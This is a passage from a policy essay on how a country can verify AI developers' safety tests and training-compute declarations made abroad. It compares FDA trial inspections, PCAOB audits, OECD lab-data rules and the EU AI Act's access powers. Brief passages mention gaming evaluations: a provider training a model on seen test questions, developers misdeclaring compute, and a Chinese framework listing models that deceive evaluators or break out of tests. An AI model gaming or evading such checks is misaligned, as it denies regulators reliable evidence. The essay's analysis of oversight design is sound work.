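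The FDA does care where trials take place, however. Its officials insisted that their position was "not protectionism", but a senior representative told BioSpace that the agency also wants early research to return to the United States. Goodwin notes a proposal to halve the application fee for some drugs whose first human trials are based there. That makes it harder for a foreign company to tell whether an inspector is coming because the site looks risky or because Washington would prefer the trial to be elsewhere.

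In November, the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, announced its allegation of a blocked inspection in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026). IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) reports the committee's claim that an investigator at the 5th PLA Medical Center in Beijing obstructed the FDA in 2021 and again in 2024 by requiring its inspectors to recognise Beijing's claims over Taiwan. The allegation does not establish that the hospital's data were false. The committee recommended banning results from Chinese military hospitals and from trial sites in Xinjiang. It also said that five large drugmakers had agreed not to start new trials at the military hospitals.

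If the account is accurate, the hospital offered entry, but on terms that no American official could accept. The FDA's September statement, which Goodwin quotes, seems to refer to such cases when it mentions access "conditioned on agreements the FDA cannot execute". A demand about Taiwan is very weak evidence of whether the hospital's patient records are accurate, because an honest hospital under the same political orders would make it too. The FDA still has good reason to exclude the data, because it can't validate them.

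### Auditors in China

American investors depend on auditors to check the accounts of listed companies. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, the auditor's record of what it checked and found. Work papers support a set of accounts much as job logs support a compute-use declaration.

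The law covers foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspected firms in dozens of countries, but for more than a decade the Chinese authorities blocked it from inspecting audit work in mainland China and Hong Kong audits of companies with business on the mainland. In 2013 the board signed a memorandum with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on producing documents for its investigations. The memorandum did not lead to regular inspections, and the board later complained that even the promised cooperation was insufficient. Chinese companies continued to list in New York, so the refusal had few consequences for them or their government.

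In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales of about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million). The case gave little support to advocates of inspecting auditors, because Luckin's auditor had found signs of the fraud. But it made Chinese companies' accounts a political issue, and Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December.

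Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from completely inspecting or investigating audit firms there. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, identifies the listed companies that use those firms. If a company is identified for three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in its shares on exchanges and over the counter. A company can avoid the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect.

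On 16 December 2021 the board determined that it could not completely inspect or investigate firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. During 2022 the SEC named more than a hundred companies, and in July it added Alibaba to its provisional list. The Senate had already passed a bill to shorten the time limit to two years.

On 26 August 2022 the board signed a protocol with the two Chinese authorities. Under it, the board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its staff would see complete, unredacted work papers and could keep the information they needed, except for certain personal data that they could only view. They could also interview anyone involved in the audits and take their testimony.

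The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected four audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew the 2021 determinations, which stopped the countdown. Two weeks later, Congress nevertheless shortened the countdown to two years.

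The board published its inspection reports in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency means that, in the inspectors' view, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. The rate across all the firms the board inspected in 2022 was about 40 percent. Eight audits are a small sample, and the board tends to pick risky ones, so the results do not establish that seven in eight Chinese audits are deficient. The board also said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar rates. Even so, investors had relied on these firms for years while the board was unable to discover such deficiencies.

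Access also led to penalties. In November 2023, PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms agreed to pay $7 million in total after the board found that staff had shared answers on internal training tests.

The board did not restore its determinations in 2023 or 2024. China has to keep cooperating, because a new determination would again set a deadline for affected companies to find another auditor, now two years.

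### Why the door opened

China and the board had disagreed about access for over a decade, but they reached an agreement within two years of the Act because it made refusing more damaging. More than 200 Chinese companies, together worth hundreds of billions of dollars, were listed in the United States, and the Act put their place in the market at risk. It specified the consequence in advance and gave the SEC no general power to excuse a company that had run out of time. The FDA's rule is less strict because the agency may either refuse the data or agree on another check, so a company can hope for another check.

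The Act also depended on a fairly clear test of access. The board could tell whether it had chosen the audits itself and whether the work papers were complete. It tested its access on actual audits before it withdrew its determinations, rather than accept a promise. A hospital that lets inspectors in only if they endorse a claim about Taiwan would fail such a test.

This explanation calls for caution. Chinese share prices had fallen heavily by 2022, and Beijing had other reasons to calm foreign investors. Some of the most sensitive records may also have moved out of inspectors' reach, because two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A threat of delisting can persuade a government to allow inspections while also leading the companies with the most secret records to leave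 the exchange.

An AI regulator could copy much of this design. C could let a developer rely on a compute-use declaration only if C's inspectors can choose which days of the job log to read, see the full entries, take copies and interview the operator's staff. If B blocked these inspections two years in a row, C would ban the sale of models trained there until the developer moved its training or B allowed the inspections. The threat would be much more credible from the EU or the United States than from a country whose market the developer could do without. It would be weaker still against a developer that lets anyone download its model for free.

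The burden might also fall on the wrong party. The Chinese companies could not order Beijing to admit the board, but they were important enough for Beijing to care what happened to them. A small developer renting chips in B may have no such influence. Being able to move its next training run would help only if it learned of the problem before paying for the current one.

### Is there good clinical practice for AI tests?

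Inspectors need a standard to judge the work against. FDA inspectors can compare a clinic's records with the approved protocol, and PCAOB inspectors can compare work papers with auditing standards. If C sent inspectors to the office in A where the developer tested its model, they could confirm that the reported tests took place. They would find it harder to judge whether the developer had tested the model properly.

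Parts of good clinical practice would transfer quite easily. Before a safety evaluation, a developer could write down which version of the model it would test, how many attempts the model would get, which tools the model could use and what would count as a failure. It could keep every transcript, including those from abandoned runs, and record who scored the answers and whether their pay depended on the result. An inspector could then look for the AI equivalent of running several analyses and reporting the best one, a common abuse in drug research.

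There is less agreement about what makes an AI safety test adequate than about what makes a drug trial adequate. American law requires "adequate and well-controlled" studies to show that a drug works, and companies and regulators have had decades to work out what that means. They can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The result of a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on how hard the testers try to draw out that ability, and there is no accepted standard for how hard they should try. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluations should be rigorous and reproducible, but much of the method is left to the developer.

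Another advantage for drug inspectors is that some records come from people other than the company. A hospital keeps charts to treat its patients, so an inspector can compare them with what the company reported. In an AI safety evaluation, the developer may build the model, design the test, run it, score it and store the only transcripts. A complete and consistent file would then show that the developer kept good records, but an inspector would have few independent documents to check it against. Outside testers who kept their own copies of the transcripts would help.

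An inspector checking compute has less need of an agreed scientific method, because the question is how many chips ran for how long. The data-centre operator in B has its own reasons to record this, since it bills the developer for the time. C's inspectors could compare the invoices with the job log and the number of chips in the building. If the developer declared 23 days and the operator charged for 29, they would know to ask about the other six days. But they would be inspecting only the building the developer had told them about, and that building's records would not show a further six days on rented chips in another country.

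## The view that the home country's check should be accepted

C would not need to send inspectors to A if A's regulator had already examined the work. On this view, C should confirm that A's regulator is competent and then accept its checks, much as most countries let visitors drive on a foreign licence.

One reason to accept the home country's check is that few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, among the largest government bodies that do this, has roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Suppose twelve frontier models appear in a year and testing each one properly takes six specialists four weeks. A single authority could test them all with about six full-time staff. If fifteen countries each ran every test, they would need about ninety. *What Should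 be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, which compares nine areas of AI policy, lists model evaluations among those where international governance would bring strong benefits. Uneven capacity between governments is one of the factors it considers.

Repeating a test can still be useful, because a safety evaluation is partly a search for failures and a second team may find one that the first missed. If each team has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular way around a model's safeguards, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of two teams working independently will find it.

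Supporters also worry about theft. Some tests require the model's weights, and each site that holds a copy is another place they could be stolen from. If each site has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, fifteen sites have a 14 percent chance of at least one theft. This argument does not apply to tests that C can run by sending questions to the developer's own servers, but developers may refuse this access too. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, and the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. Most governments can't test a model like that themselves, so they have to rely on someone else's test or go without one.

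The last argument is that the home authority has legal powers that outsiders lack. A's regulator does have such powers over the safety tests that the developer ran in A. But the data centre is in B, so C would need B to check the compute-use declaration.

### How chemical regulators came to accept each other's tests

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must show regulators how toxic it is. Without an agreement between countries, it might have to repeat the same animal tests for each one where it sells. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under the decision, as quoted in the OECD's laboratory standard, data from chemical tests done in one member country by the agreed methods "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment".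 The system covers laboratory and environmental safety tests but not trials on people.

The agreed methods have two parts. The OECD's Test Guidelines explain how to do each test, including how many animals to use and what to measure. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) set out how a laboratory must organise and record the work. They require a written plan before the study starts, one person responsible for the whole study, quality-assurance staff who take no part in it, and an archive of the raw data. Regulators need both parts because a laboratory could follow the guidelines and still invent its results, or keep perfect records of a badly designed test.

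Regulators must accept one another's data but can draw their own conclusions from it. If a French laboratory reports that a dose of a chemical damages the livers of rats, a Japanese regulator cannot demand a new test just because the work was done in France, but it can still decide that the chemical is too dangerous to sell in Japan. C could likewise accept A's transcripts as a true record of how the model answered and apply its own standard to the answers.

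The Japanese regulator also needs a reason to believe that the French laboratory followed the rules. OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) describes a further OECD act, from 1989, as the framework for governments to recognise each other's checks on compliance. Each country runs a monitoring programme whose inspectors visit laboratories and compare finished reports with the raw data. If the Japanese regulator doubts a particular study, it can ask the French programme to audit it.

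The national programmes then undergo peer evaluation, in which a team of inspectors from other countries studies a programme's procedures, watches its staff inspect a laboratory, and reports to the other participants. France therefore has to satisfy the other participants that its inspectors are competent, but those countries do not have to inspect every French laboratory.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer starts as a provisional member, accepting data from the others while it builds its own monitoring programme. Once an evaluation team approves the programme, the others must accept the newcomer's data too. Seven countries have completed this process, including Argentina, Brazil and India. Provisional members have a reason to complete it, because they must accept foreign data before their own laboratories benefit.

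The OECD estimates that the system saves around €309 million a year and reduces animal testing. The OECD has an interest in a high figure because it runs the system, and the estimate depends on how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated. But 38 members and seven other countries have kept to the system, which suggests that regulators find it acceptable.

### Drug factories in Europe and America

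The EU and the United States have a narrower agreement about inspections of drug factories. According to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), they first signed one in 1998 but never fully implemented its section on medicines. They amended it in 2017, and this time each side assessed the other's inspectors before relying on them.

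The trade magazine PharmTech pointed out that the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries, while the EU had to assess only the FDA. During the previous seven years of preparation, FDA staff had observed the EU's audits of national agencies, and the two sides had tried out joint inspections. The agreement took effect for the first group of countries in November 2017, and the FDA recognised the last country, Slovakia, in July 2019.

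Some of the approvals were partial. FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, a web page archived in 2023, shows that the FDA did not recognise Malta's inspections of factories making sterile drugs. It recognised Slovakia's inspections only for certain ingredients of oral drugs, made in single-product factories. C could limit its recognition in the same way. For example, it could accept A's tests of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not A's tests of its hacking ability.

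Under the agreement, European authorities do not repeat the FDA's inspections of American factories, and they expect the FDA not to repeat theirs in Europe. Both sides keep the right to inspect in the other's territory at any time, and the amended text provides for reassessments. Since October 2025, EU authorities may also rely, case by case, on FDA inspections outside the United States, such as an inspection of a factory in India. In AI, C might similarly rely on A's inspection of the data centre in B, provided that B had let A's inspectors in.

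### Is there a common test for AI?

Both systems depend on a shared method and on some way for authorities to check each other. The nearest equivalent in AI is a network of government institutes that test models or study how to test them. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. It has published three joint testing exercises, all mainly about how to test and only secondarily about the models.

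In the first, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the Americans measured 96.4 percent accuracy on a set of primary-school maths problems, while Singapore measured 89.9 percent. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

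The three also disagreed on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 for the Americans, who let it reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, and 73.3 for the British, who gave it basic instructions. If C's rule had set a limit of 80, the model would have scored above or below it depending on which institute C relied on.

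*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which examined whether safeguards hold up in ten languages. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Australia repeated the tests in Mandarin, and Japan repeated them in Japanese. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people then checked its judgments. The human reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. Often the AI judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content.

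Some disagreements came from national law. The Canadian team noted that some prompts meant to test for misuse made no sense in Canada. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright there since 2016. An answer that helps someone infringe copyright in one country may be harmless in another, so C would have to read A's transcripts with its own law in mind.

The third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two models, which the report does not name, behaved safely in about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the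 judge and the language. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the part of the exercise on hacking skills. They agreed on a common set-up, tested two open models, and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference to the success rate. Chance mattered more. On one set of 79 tasks, each model had mixed results on roughly half the tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Institutes could therefore agree to make at least five attempts at every task, and rules like this could become an AI equivalent of the OECD's Test Guidelines.

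The network is still some way from agreeing on such guidelines. After its members met in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported growing agreement on core principles but said evaluators had not settled how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

The exercises compared methods. They also did not assess whether any institute was competent or impartial enough for others to rely on. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the role of every member in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of them. The United States did not take part in the third, and the researchers found no later published exercise. Labelling another institute's transcripts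 is useful, but it does not show that an institute could run the test itself or notice if someone else had run it badly.

The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly studied how agents leak data during ordinary use. A new memorandum between the UK and Australia provides for joint research, shared findings and staff exchanges. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* mentions no commitment by either country to accept the other's test results. The memorandum is more like the FDA's years of joint inspections in Europe than the agreement that followed.

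### Can C trust A to judge its own companies?

The main objection is that A may go easy on its own industry. A frontier developer may be one of A's most valuable companies, and a bad test result could cost it sales abroad. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. An institute can do that and still test honestly, but a foreign regulator can't easily verify this.

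A's institute may also see only what the developer chooses to show it. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the UK seemed to be moving away from making developers submit their models for testing. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings if it could lose access to the next model as a result. This dependence weakens the argument that the home authority has better access. A's parliament could give the institute the power to make developers hand over records, but until it does, the institute may have little more access than C has.

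Supporters reply that chemical and drug regulators face the same temptation and that peer evaluation can expose it. The FDA's partial approvals show that an assessment can be critical, even between allies. But they are better evidence that assessors can detect a lack of skill than that they can detect favouritism. An institute that favours a national champion can still follow every procedure correctly while assessors are watching. Assessors could more easily discover that an institute has no power to compel records, and C could refuse to recognise it for that reason.

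C can look for favouritism by repeating a few of A's tests. As with inspections of trial sites, a small random sample is more likely to reveal widespread leniency than a single favour. If a result differed from A's, C would still have to work out why. In the 2024 exercise, institutes with no evident reason to favour the model got results that differed by as much as nine points, and they could explain the gaps because they had shared their code and transcripts. A reliance agreement should therefore require A to give C its code and transcripts whenever C asks.

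The compute-use declaration is a harder case, because the authority that C would have to trust is in B. B earns money from its data centres and may attract more of them by inspecting leniently. It also has little to lose if a model trained there turns out to be larger than its developer declared, since the developer is in A and the customers are in C.

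## The view that the country of sale should demand access, wherever the model was built

C could also deal directly with the developer, without involving A or B. The developer wants to sell to customers in C, so C can require access to the developer's records and to the model itself as a condition of sale. The developer then has to bring the evidence to C, so C's officials do nothing on foreign soil that would need B's consent.

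Countries have long treated ordinary goods this way. A toy factory in Vietnam that sells to German families has to meet European safety rules, even though European officials have no authority over it.

Supporters add that the rule treats local and foreign developers alike, so nobody can escape it by training a model elsewhere. It also works when A has no AI rules, or when A's institute is too weak or too friendly with the industry for C to rely on its checks.

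The main weakness is that C's market gives the developer a reason to answer but does not help C check whether the answer is true. Suppose a developer would save €20 million by declaring 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the real figure was above the threshold, and would pay a fine of €300 million if caught. If it cares only about money, lying pays unless the chance of being caught is above about 7 percent. C can threaten a large fine if its market is large, but its chance of catching the lie depends on what it can learn about the data centre in B.

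The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of this approach.

### A provider outside the Union

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The wording is in Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act calls the company that develops the model and markets it under its own name the provider. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether for payment or free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can happen through downloads, cloud services, other companies' applications or an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. (The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI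 Office enforces these rules.)

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. The model in the invented case was declared at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eighty times that threshold. If C were the EU, the developer would have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must include the number of FLOP and the training time.

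The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm. The provider must then also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains that providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

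Before selling a general-purpose model in the EU, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. Under Article 54, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has written the required documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and give the AI Office the information it requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU who may warn it of a problem, although the representative will know little beyond what the provider sends. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, not the representative.

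A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include the information needed to show this, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The deadline is early because developers plan training runs carefully and allocate the computing in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. If the developer books ten thousand chips in B for more than 29 days, it knows from the first day that it will cross the threshold. Its notice would then be due after 14 days, when the run has used less than half of the 10^25 FLOP. A regulator notified this early can ask questions while the run is still under way.

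The European Commission may not hear of a model built abroad. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. A foreign developer could argue that it has not yet decided whether to sell in the EU and so owes no notice. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without being notified, but it would first have to find out about the model.

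### From documents to weights

*Article 91* gives the European Commission its mildest power, which is to request the required documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could ask the developer for the job logs from B and the operator's invoices, but it could not use this article to question the operator, because the article covers only the provider and its representative.

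The Commission may fine a provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore face the €300 million fine in the example above. A start-up with €20 million in turnover could face a fine of €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover.

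The AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but leaves open how much access a provider must give. The Commission answered that question in detailed rules adopted on 20 July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

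Under the regulation, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- use of the model through an API, or the internal access that the provider's own staff have
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure used for hosting the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running

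The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that any employee has. Weights and internal access allow tests that are impossible from outside.

Providers may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the decision can set a minimum speed. Speed matters because a test that needs 100,000 answers takes more than eleven days if the provider's server returns one every ten seconds, but less than three hours if it returns ten a second.

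The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A provider that could read the test questions might train the next version of its model to pass the test.

The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When it assesses independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract during at least the previous twelve months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. This flexibility may be necessary because few people can test a frontier model and many of them have worked with the companies. The experts must declare their interests,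 keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. A provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

These powers let the Commission repeat the developer's safety and capability tests on the version of the model on sale, and run tests of its own. They help much less with the compute-use declaration, because nothing on the list refers to the chips that trained the model or the records of what those chips did.

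### Can the Commission enter a data centre abroad?

Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation gives the Commission a right to enter a provider's premises, in the EU or anywhere else. "Access to the infrastructure used for hosting" most naturally means technical access to the servers that run the model for users. The data centre in B may have been used to train the model but never to host it.

Employee-level access might extend to job records held in B. If the developer's engineers in A can open those records, the Commission could ask to see them too. The developer could answer that an evaluation of a model does not extend to the accounts of the data centre that trained it. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would see only what the developer's staff can see, and B might object to foreign officials reading files on its servers.

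Lawmakers did add a power of entry elsewhere in the Act when they amended it in July 2026. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, AI Office staff can enter an operator's premises, examine and copy its records, question its employees and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. But the power covers only premises "located in the Union", and it applies to certain AI systems (products built on models) rather than to the models themselves. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the Office suspected that a chatbot broke the rules, and the same company made both the chatbot and its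 model, it could therefore visit the company's Dublin branch but not the data centre in B.

A visit to a local office may not produce much either. In December 2025 the Commission searched premises in Ireland while investigating Temu, an online retailer that sells to European consumers, under a different EU law, on foreign subsidies. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission has since taken the preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its management, IT systems and business records.

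### The first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model specialised in cybersecurity, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access. A Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for it.

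The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on the 26th.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, including Chinese ones. The Commission did not name the recipients.

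One set of questions covered safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and whether they follow the evaluators' advice. The other set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Published accounts of the questions do not mention training compute.

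The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, which governs AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but it may face a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. Article 91 has no voluntary requests. The provider or its representative must supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so, whatever the letter's title.

The Commission's later steps have been preparatory. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission said it was building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

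The episode is fair evidence that the regulator of a large market can question companies on other continents without help from the companies' home governments, but it does not yet show that the answers are complete. The Commission will face a harder test when it doubts an answer and orders a developer to hand over its weights.

### What triggers the American and Chinese rules

The EU's rules depend on where a model is available. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not mention where the training takes place. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic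 risks and follow it. A court might still require some connection with California before applying the law to a company that trained abroad and sold nothing in the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar compute and revenue thresholds but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. California asks developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by saying it used none. The penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.01 percent of it to a $1 million penalty.

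Neither law would apply to the hypothetical developer, even if it had lied, because a 29-day run on its chips reaches only a tenth of the American threshold.

China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that some companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before launch. Regulators can also look back at how the company trained the model, inspecting its training data, the labels people added to it, and the model's algorithms.

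A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has also published version 3.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and neither it nor the binding rules give outside evaluators an enforceable right to watch a training run.

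| Rules | What brings a foreign developer under them | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Making a general-purpose model available in the EU | No regular audit in the Act, but the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | None required; the developer discloses any use of outside evaluators |
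| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating such a model at least partly in New York; most duties also depend on revenue | None required |
| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing for some services; regulators can inspect training data and algorithms |

California's trigger is the widest on paper, but it depends on a fact about training that the state may not be able to check. A trigger based on sales is easier to apply because C can see what is on sale within its borders. C then has to use the sale to obtain evidence about the training.

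### A provider with nothing to seize

Suppose the developer has no office, bank account or staff in C and sells access to its model over the internet, and C fines it for a false declaration. Courts in A will probably not collect the fine, because courts generally do not enforce another state's penalties. The developer's representative in C would not owe the fine either, at least under a law like the EU's.

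C can still stop the sales. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The new regulation also lets it block a model urgently, before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. China's generative AI rules require the internet regulator to arrange technical measures against foreign services that do not comply.

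How much this hurts the developer depends on how much it earns in C. If it makes €5 million a year there, it will not hand over weights that cost €500 million to produce, and may leave. If it does, C's customers lose the product and C learns nothing about the model. A blocked developer might also keep many of its customers, since people can often get around a national block.

C could require a deposit before the first sale and keep it if the declaration proved false. This would make the threat of a fine credible against a company with no local assets. However, it would also keep out small honest developers that could not raise the money, and C would still have to prove that the declaration was false. The EU requires no such deposit.

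### A model that anyone can download

The Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, so the Act applies even to developers who give away open-weight models. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a free licence, does not have to appoint a representative or write some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

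This creates a gap where C most needs information. If the invented developer releases its model openly and declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it needs no representative in the EU and does not have to prepare the document that would state the model's training compute. Both exemptions end above 10^25 FLOP. The developer is therefore excused from keeping the evidence ready on the basis of the same figure that C wants to check. The Commission could still request the information under Article 91, but it would have to write to an address in A and might get no reply.

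The threat to close the market is also weak against a developer that earns nothing from European downloads. Existing copies will keep working, and other websites can offer new ones. Zhao sees the same weakness in China's approach, because releasing weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public.

C does have power over the companies within its borders that host the model or build products on it. It could require them to test the model or stop using it. These companies could answer questions about their own safeguards, but they would know no more than C about what happened in B. However, C does not need the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public.

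### A model that the company keeps to itself

A developer might use its best model only inside the company, to write software and do research, in which case the model would have no customers for C to cut off.

The EU's rules cover some internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model used only for internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. At first sight, a frontier developer cannot avoid the Act by keeping its model private.

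Location limits this, however, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". The rules may well apply if the developer's staff in Paris work with the model, but probably not if only its staff in A do. Other cases fall in between, such as when engineers in A use the unreleased model to write most of the code for a product that the company sells in the EU. The Commission could argue that the model is essential to the product. The company could reply that the model is a development tool, and that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

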